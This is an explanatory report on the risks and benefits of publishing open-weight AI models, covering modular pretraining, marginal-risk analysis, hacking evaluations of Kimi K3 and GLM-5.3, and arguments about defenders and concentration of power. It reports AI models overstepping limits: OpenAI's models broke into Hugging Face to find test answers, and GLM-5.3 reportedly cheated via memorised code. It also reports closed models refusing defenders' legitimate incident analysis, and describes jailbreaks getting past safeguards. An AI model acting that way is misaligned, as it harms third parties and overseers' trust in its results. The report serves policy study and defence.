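Filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it works poorly on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because a model can pick those up from almost anything. Hacking is probably the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of how software fails, and a developer that removed it would offer a worse programming model.

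### Knowledge in removable modules

A filter also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second model for them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a method, called GRAM, that produces both versions in one training run. They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for every restricted subject. The output of a layer's main processing block is then

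h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the shared core, each of the other Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the software always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved customers.

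Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible combinations. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the resulting model was about as resistant to a small amount of retraining. GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. When only half of the training text was labelled, the filtered model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model that had received 85 per cent of the training. The GRAM model did only as well as one that had received 60 per cent, apparently because what it learns from unlabelled virology text also tends to end up in the virology module.

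These experiments measured how well models predict text, not what they can help a person do. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to work with. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, adds that none of the company's production models use the method and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Amodei nevertheless called modular training promising in Anthropic's July statement, and argued that testing should settle whether developers can make open-weight models safe enough.

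### Flaws that spread to derived models

Release can also cause harm that nobody intends. Developers have built over 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If a widely used base model contains a bias or a security weakness, the models built on it may inherit the flaw, and many products can fail in the same way at once. The original developer can publish a fix, but Tse and colleagues stress that it works only where downstream developers adopt it. Developers who fine-tuned the old version may have to fine-tune and test the new one. Others may have stopped maintaining models that people still use.

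It can even be hard to find out who is affected. An open-weight model often passes through several hands, in different countries, before it reaches a product. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these people could insert a hidden behaviour, and that the long chain makes it hard to identify who is responsible. They describe research on inferring a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help trace affected copies but would not repair them.

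Central control has a comparable weakness. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all its users at once, and they had to wait for OpenAI to reverse the change. Someone who runs an open-weight model can keep a version that works, and outside researchers can look for faults in the weights and publish fixes. A flaw in an open-weight model is therefore likely to last longest among users who have neither the skill nor the time to maintain their models.

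### Closed models are attacked too

Critics of this emphasis on irreversibility reply that closed models are not secure either. People regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and Rathi and Radford note that some that take little effort defeat even the filters around closed models. The developer cannot take back an answer obtained this way, just as it cannot take back a downloaded model.

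But a jailbreak gives an attacker less than the weights do. The developer may notice it, close the account and block the technique, and the attacker then has to start again. Someone with a modified open-weight model can use it indefinitely without being seen. The difference is small if a single answer is enough to cause the harm, and large if the attacker needs help for weeks, as in a long hacking campaign.

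Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, which would be as irreversible as releasing them, and the developer might not know who had them. But theft is only a possibility, while publication makes the loss of control certain. If a developer expects a 10 per cent chance of theft within a year, it still has a 90 per cent chance of retaining control over that year by keeping the weights private. A thief who wants an advantage also has a reason not to share the files, although the LLaMA leak shows that one person with access can make a restricted model public.

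A harder objection is that dangerous abilities spread even if no particular model's weights do. Open-weight models now tend to match closed ones within months. In that time, a closed developer can improve its safeguards and software makers can fix security holes. Once an open-weight model offers the same help, anyone the closed service turns away can use it instead.

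## Marginal risk: what a release adds to existing danger

Someone whom a closed service turns away may find the same help in a textbook, through a search engine or from last year's open-weight model. A new release therefore does not cause all the harm that people do with it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools:

M = E[harm with the release] − E[harm without it]

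where E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

Suppose that criminals try to break into 1,000 small companies a year, that 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The release of a new open-weight model then leads to 1,200 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 2.5 per cent, so 30 succeed and the expected harm is $15 million. The marginal risk is $5 million a year. Even if the criminals used the new model in all 30 successful attacks, blaming it for every one would overstate its effect threefold, because 20 would have succeeded without it.

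The harm that would have occurred without the release is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe it once the weights are out. It includes what criminals would have done with closed services, whose safeguards stop only some requests, and with models that other developers will publish later. If a rival will release an equally capable model in four months, the first release adds only four months of harm, or about $1.7 million.

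Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. A state hacking unit with its own specialists may gain little from a model that makes a beginner dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions because their testers assumed different attackers.

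### Six steps, applied to security holes

The standard method for analysing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors include academics and staff of organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They divide the analysis into six steps, and one of their examples is the use of a model to find security holes in software:

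1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding holes. They also need only one that works, while defenders have to deal with them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies protect systems in several layers, search their own software for holes and pay outsiders who report them.
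4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. A closed service can monitor its customers, but it would struggle to tell a criminal's search for holes from an engineer's.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
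6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators made these much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find. Of the seven earlier studies they checked, covering different kinds of misuse, six left out or only partly completed at least one step. A study with such a gap may be right that a model gives dangerous help, but it has not shown that the help is new.

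As its designers acknowledge, the method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The conclusion about security holes depended on the capabilities of models in early 2024. The fourth and sixth steps need new answers whenever a much better model appears.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges. They then compared the retrained models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

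Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, which fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A release that adds little to what such models already offer has low marginal risk, but this is partly because earlier releases had already made so much available.

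OpenAI tested what others could turn the model into, but only with the training methods and tools available in August 2025. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, though it published the method for others to use.

### Trials with people

A model may answer biology questions well without helping anyone carry out a task. Researchers measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with similar people who have only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is called uplift.

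Kapoor and colleagues cite two such experiments from early 2024, neither of which found a significant effect. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks related to planning a biological attack, and let some of each group use GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but differences this small could be due to chance. The research organisation RAND had teams playing attackers write plans, some with a language model, and experts judged those plans no more workable than the rest.

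A written plan does not show whether a beginner could carry it out in the laboratory, where they are likely to fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Among those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, but the range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

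That range includes both a slight handicap and more than a doubling, so the trial does not show that models are harmless. But it is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could quickly turn a novice into a competent virologist. On general tests, open-weight models have since overtaken the systems used in all three trials, so these results provide little evidence about the uplift from a late-2026 model. Results from novices also don't show how much a model would help trained biologists who lack one particular skill.

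### Kimi K3, tested before the weights were out

Tests of hacking ability are easier to repeat because a model can attempt the whole task on a simulated system. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so the results were available before the release became irreversible.

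The first test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model must build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and earns partial credit for intermediate steps. Full success means being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24 per cent.

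The second test was AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure the attack could be completed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access.

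How much risk Kimi K3 adds depends on which model it is compared with. Compared with the best closed models, it seems to add nothing. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and members of the public cannot do that. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone whom closed services reliably refuse, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, which Kimi K3 clearly outperformed.

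A poor result can also understate a model's abilities. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, testers could run only some of the hacking evaluations, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### GLM-5.3

A month later Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, and two weeks after that it published the weights. By Z.ai's own measurements, the model was about as good as the best closed models at finding security holes but worse at exploiting them.

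| Z.ai's results, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported them | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding holes) | 84.5 per cent | 83.8 per cent |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4 per cent | 78.0 per cent |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

Whether GLM-5.3 is "as good at hacking" as Mythos 5 depends on the test, as the gap between the first two rows shows. This is a good reason to analyse each threat separately, as Kapoor and colleagues do.

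On 29 September, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations since April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). Chance could easily produce the difference between those success rates of 12 and 14 per cent. In May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could gain full control in 21 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and that only one other model had gained it in any, succeeding in two.

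Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulations, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, although defenders could benefit too. If both findings are right, much of the marginal risk comes from the difference in safeguards, because a closed model already had the ability but few criminals could have used it there.

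Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments see its rival's models as dangerous. It also chose the methods of attack, and although Claude resisted some simple ones, others may still get past its safeguards. Z.ai has the opposite interest, since high scores advertise its model, yet its figures also show a large jump.

Outside testers broadly support the finding on ability:

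- CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking in an assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes.

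GLM-5.3 succeeded in three out of 13 attacks, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Its attacks included using access to a single application to reach internal services and coordinating work across several machines. Irregular had seen the same progress begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Such memory helps much less with a company's private software, which the model has never seen. Closed models did the same, so the problem affects estimates of GLM-5.3's practical ability more than its ranking against them.

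### Misuse so far

These tests measure what an attacker could do, but actual attacks depend on how many people try. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs then circulating were not very good. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

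Lambert (2026) returned to the question at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a rush of serious security holes had become public, including one in the programming platform GitLab. He described this "Black October" as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. While he was writing, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but he was cautious about that case because thieves have robbed the industry for years. He took reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

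These events make the reassurance of early October look premature, though they do not establish that open-weight models caused new harm. Published security holes are often found by defenders and may never have led to an attack. A theft also does not show which model, if any, the thieves used.

Even then, the lack of a traced attack was weak evidence. Developers of closed models can report misuse from their own records, but a developer has no such records when someone runs a model on a private machine. Investigators usually recover the malicious program but not the conversation that produced it, and a careful attacker may go unnoticed for months.

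Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone has carried out a serious attack with GLM-5.3. If investigators had a 10 per cent chance of publicly tracing such an attack to the model within six weeks, then six weeks without a report should lower the observer's estimate to about 28 per cent. If they had an 80 per cent chance, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. How much the lack of reports should reassure the observer depends almost entirely on how well investigators can trace attacks to models, which they probably do badly when the weights are open.

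Misuse of open image generators is much better documented, partly because victims can see the result. Researchers could observe both the harm and what open models added to it. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents involving sexual images of identifiable people. People could already make these images with software such as Photoshop, but open models let those without the skill produce them in large numbers, and many of the models run on a laptop or a phone. The closed image services of the time could refuse such requests.

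### Many small additions

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Successive developers can therefore each show correctly that their own model adds little harm, while the total becomes large.

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 10 per cent, and expected harm starts at $10 million a year. Ten releases that each raise expected harm by the full 10 per cent bring it to $10 million × 1.1¹⁰, or about $26 million a year. Every release complies with the rule, even though nobody has decided that the total increase of $16 million is acceptable.

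ExploitBench scores changed in a similar way in the summer of 2026. The first two figures come from UK AISI and CAISI, and the third from Z.ai. The comparison seems fair, because Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 was almost the same as the governments'.

| Open-weight release | Score, per cent | Points above the model before | Points above GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | 24 | – | – |
| Kimi K3, July | 32 | 8 | 8 |
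| GLM-5.3, August | 54.4 | 22.4 | 30.4 |

A rule barring releases that added more than 25 points would have allowed both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although together they added 30. But points on a test don't measure harm. Kimi K3 could not complete any exploits on this benchmark, so its 8 points may have helped attackers very little. A later gain of the same size could matter far more if it turned failed attempts into working exploits.

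One remedy is for regulators to compare every new model with the tools people had on a fixed date, such as June 2026, and limit the total increase in risk. But once the total has passed the limit, this rule can block models that add little risk. A model that scored 40 per cent on ExploitBench in September would have exceeded GLM-5.2 by 16 points, yet blocking it would have protected hardly anyone, because GLM-5.3 was already available. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer's decision to release, because the developer can affect only what its own release adds. The total matters to a government or a group of developers that can influence many releases.

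Suppose two developers have equally good models ready, and releasing one or both would raise expected harm from $10 million to $15 million. Each developer can say that its own release adds nothing if the other goes ahead. If both release for that reason, together they add $5 million in expected harm, which they could have avoided by agreeing to wait. The claim that "someone else will release it anyway" may be true for each developer only because the other believes it too.

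Closed models also raise the baseline. If people can easily get dangerous help from a closed service, an open release of equal ability adds less risk. Better safeguards on closed models make the world safer overall, but they also increase the marginal risk of open ones. A low marginal risk may mean only that dangerous help is already easy to get.

The total does not have to keep growing. Software makers repair security holes, so an exploit that works in August may be useless by December, and defenders can also use each new model. The danger grows when releases come faster than the repairs. In the 10 per cent example, if better defences cut expected harm by 9 per cent between releases, they would almost cancel the increases.

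## Defenders, attackers and the concentration of power

Defenders who repair software can use a released model just as attackers can, so the harm a release adds depends on which side gains more. Supporters of open weights argue that defenders gain at least as much as attackers, and that keeping the best models closed gives a few companies and governments too much power.

Both arguments appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and Dario Amodei published a reply three days later.

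### The argument about defenders

The letter's case on security needs three premises:

1. Attackers will have advanced AI whether or not developers publish weights.
2. Defenders need models of similar ability, and closed services will not supply them to everyone who needs them.
3. Once many teams have such models, they can find and repair weaknesses at least as fast as attackers exploit them.

The signatories concede that developers cannot control a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

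Amodei accepted much of the letter in his reply, which Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that evidence could settle the matter.

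The signatories claimed slightly less than he suggested. They wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability", which could be true even if attackers gained more. But a case for release on security grounds needs the third premise, and the letter supports it mainly by analogy with open-source software.

### Who has to wait

The usual reason for withholding a model is to delay attackers while defenders prepare. It also delays any defender who can't get access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses both delays. A group without the model may steal it, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release. If the group finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

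e^(−λt)

An immediate release would raise the group's chance of having the ability at that time by the same amount. In Commey's example, λ is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers, who would wait about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who would wait about 17 months.

| After one year | Chance of having found a substitute | What immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61 per cent | 39 points |
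| Defenders | 50 per cent | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to zero | Nearly 100 points |

In this example, release helps casual criminals most, defenders less, and a state's hackers least, since they would often have found another way. The first premise is therefore sound for sophisticated attackers but weak for others, at least until another open-weight model of similar ability appears.

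The rates are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute. Any of the four policies in the analysis, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, can be best depending on the values assumed.

### Hugging Face investigates a break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. Their requests had to include real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead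 of the usual days, and the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for an internal hacking test, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

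The case supports the second premise, because a defender in an emergency could not get the help it needed from the closed models it tried. It also supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe. But Hugging Face had its own specialists and powerful computers, which most victims lack, and its business depends on open models. The company said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a tested model of their own ready before an attack.

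Closed developers can also make exceptions for defenders. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would have had to send the attack data to an outside company.

Restricted access has already produced a great deal of defensive work. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations that received Mythos Preview from Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

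Large software makers are the easiest defenders for a developer to select. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which examines schemes that give defenders better access than others, warns that favouring some defenders may raise competition problems. It also says that poorly funded defenders, such as utilities, need more investment in security. A small organisation can use open weights without a developer's approval, provided it has someone who knows how.

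### How quickly a defence reaches people

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. The third premise therefore depends on how fast the whole process is, and AI speeds up some parts of it more than others.

There is good reason to expect better tools to favour defenders eventually. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little in a system's security, but tends to help the defender when both invest heavily, because the defender can then hope to find every flaw.

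Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share f of them independently. Attackers can use the flaws they have found and defenders have not:

usable flaws = 100 · f · (1 − f)

If AI raises f, the share of flaws that each side finds, from 10 to 50 per cent, the number of flaws that attackers can use rises from 9 to 25 out of 100. If f then reaches 90 per cent, the number falls back to 9. These figures assume that defenders repair everything they find. For a company that installs only half of the repairs in time, the number keeps rising as both sides' tools improve, from about 10 to 38 and then to 50.

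Many companies are closer to the second case. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often have to test an update first, and may have to shut a system down to install it.

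A published fix can help attackers before it protects users, because it reveals where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six successive Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total. Similar spending on Chrome produced no working attack.

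Closed models can also turn software fixes into attacks. Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic. The release of GLM-5.3 gave this ability to people whom Anthropic would never have approved to use Mythos Preview. Software makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, but they can't install the updates for every business.

Attackers and defenders are both interested in open-weight models. Axios reported that in June the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could bypass its safeguards. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These reports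 don't show which side has gained more. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

The comparison looks worse for defenders in biology:

| | Flaw in a web browser | Flaw in a company's systems | New pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A computer | A computer | A laboratory, materials and skill |
| What defenders must do | Issue one update to all users | Test and install the repair at each company | Develop, test, make and distribute vaccines or drugs |
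| Time needed | About a week for routine Firefox and Chrome updates | Often more than two weeks | Many months or years |

Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, to argue that defence would take years even in the best case. Americans in fact received their first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but producing and distributing enough for the world took much longer. Even if a model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

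Laboratory work slows attackers too, and the 2025 trial with novices found no clear evidence that chatbots helped them complete it. The argument for wide access is therefore weakest for a model that could supply the missing practical skill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights have clear benefits, but singles out expert-level virology as an ability that could let untrained people cause a catastrophe. It argues that releasing the weights of a model with that ability would be irresponsible.

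### What researchers gain

The signatories also argue that open weights make AI safer because many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei doubts that this necessarily follows.

Research on tamper resistance gives the signatories some support. TamperBench relied on public weights to run its attacks. Rosati and colleagues could dispute the results of *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues had published the models from their experiment. Neither study required a company's permission to run tests or publish an unwelcome result. The work also showed that the safeguards in those models were weak, and this finding did not fix the copies already in circulation.

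Outsiders can study closed models only on terms agreed with the developer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Their study may be excellent, but other researchers could not repeat it without similar access, and OpenAI has since locked away the unreleased model involved.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights, but opposes publishing the weights of the most capable systems. This position is reasonable for research that works equally well on smaller or older models. It hinders research and auditing more when a behaviour appears only in the strongest models, which are also the ones outsiders most need to check.

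### The argument about power

The case against relying on closed models also has three premises:

1. People, companies and governments will depend on advanced AI for important work.
2. Whoever controls a closed model can watch its users, refuse them or cut them off, and a government can order the developer to do so.
3. People who hold their own copy of the weights escape much of this control.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let communities in developing regions adapt frontier models to their needs and let more people influence how societies govern AI.

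Some supporters suspect that closed developers want to protect their position. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" in revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI later signed the letter, which fits poorly with that charge, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But the argument about power does not depend on the companies' motives, because a well-meaning company can still have too much control.

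### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

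Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

The government relented in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, DW reported. OpenAI complained that such controls kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

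These events are strong evidence for the second premise. A single letter cut off customers around the world from two leading models, and neither the customers nor Anthropic could prevent it. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model running on a customer's own machines in this way.

Open-weight models gave those customers a fallback, but an inferior one. GLM-5.2, released four days after the order, was well behind Fable 5. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reported that companies such as Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese open-weight models, but mainly to save money.

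The power to withdraw a model is also one of the main safety advantages of keeping it closed. If Fable 5 had been seriously dangerous, the order would have limited the damage. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not come from a fair and transparent process set out in law. Better laws could prevent some abuses of the power while preserving it, but they offer little protection to people whose governments ignore the law.

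### Dissidents

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that open-weight models protect activists. Activists who plan a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leave a record on a company's computers. A government can demand that record, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal it. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have. A model on the activist's own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein's foundation has helped activists use AI to build tools for organising protests securely and supporting the families of jailed dissidents.

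Running a model locally protects against only some threats. Police can still seize the laptop or infect it with spyware, and a government can block the download site, though activists can pass the files from hand to hand. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. Activists who rent a larger open-weight model from a host must again trust a company with their text.

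Models that run on a good personal computer are about a year behind the frontier, but they can do many of the tasks Gladstein describes, such as drafting a leaflet or summarising documents. The needs of dissidents are therefore a strong reason to keep publishing small models and a weaker reason to publish every frontier model immediately.

### Hardware, governments and the firms that choose

Free weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that hardware restricts local users to small open models, which are typically weaker than closed ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) concludes that openness alone does not distribute power, because access to computing, data and expertise remains unequal.

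This objection is strongest for the largest models. A test cited in jyn's *a year to fix security* found that GLM-5.3-Flash can produce about 20 tokens a second on a graphics processor costing about $6,000. The processor is too expensive for most individuals, but a newspaper or a small company could afford it. Users of larger models can also choose between hosts, so no single company can cut them off. A government could still order every host in its territory to stop serving a model.

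Authoritarian states can use open weights too. Amodei is more worried about the models that such states build themselves. The most dangerous might be one trained in secret for an army or a security service. China has its own laboratories, so it loses little when a foreign developer withholds weights. A poorer dictatorship without a laboratory gains more from a free model, and so do its opponents. The dictatorship may make better use of the model than its opponents, because it can combine it with police records and far more computing power than they can afford.

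Finally, a few companies still decide what everyone else can download. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls this infrastructural power, meaning control over what is made open, when and on what conditions. For example, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Developers also choose the values they train into a model, which users can change only if they have the skill to fine-tune it.

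Publishing a model's weights limits this power because the developer cannot take them back, even if it withholds its next model. How much independence an old copy gives depends on the work. A newspaper can go on summarising documents with a two-year-old model, but a security team facing attackers who use the newest models needs a recent one, and must still wait for a developer to publish it or approve the team's access.

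## How developers decide whether and when to release

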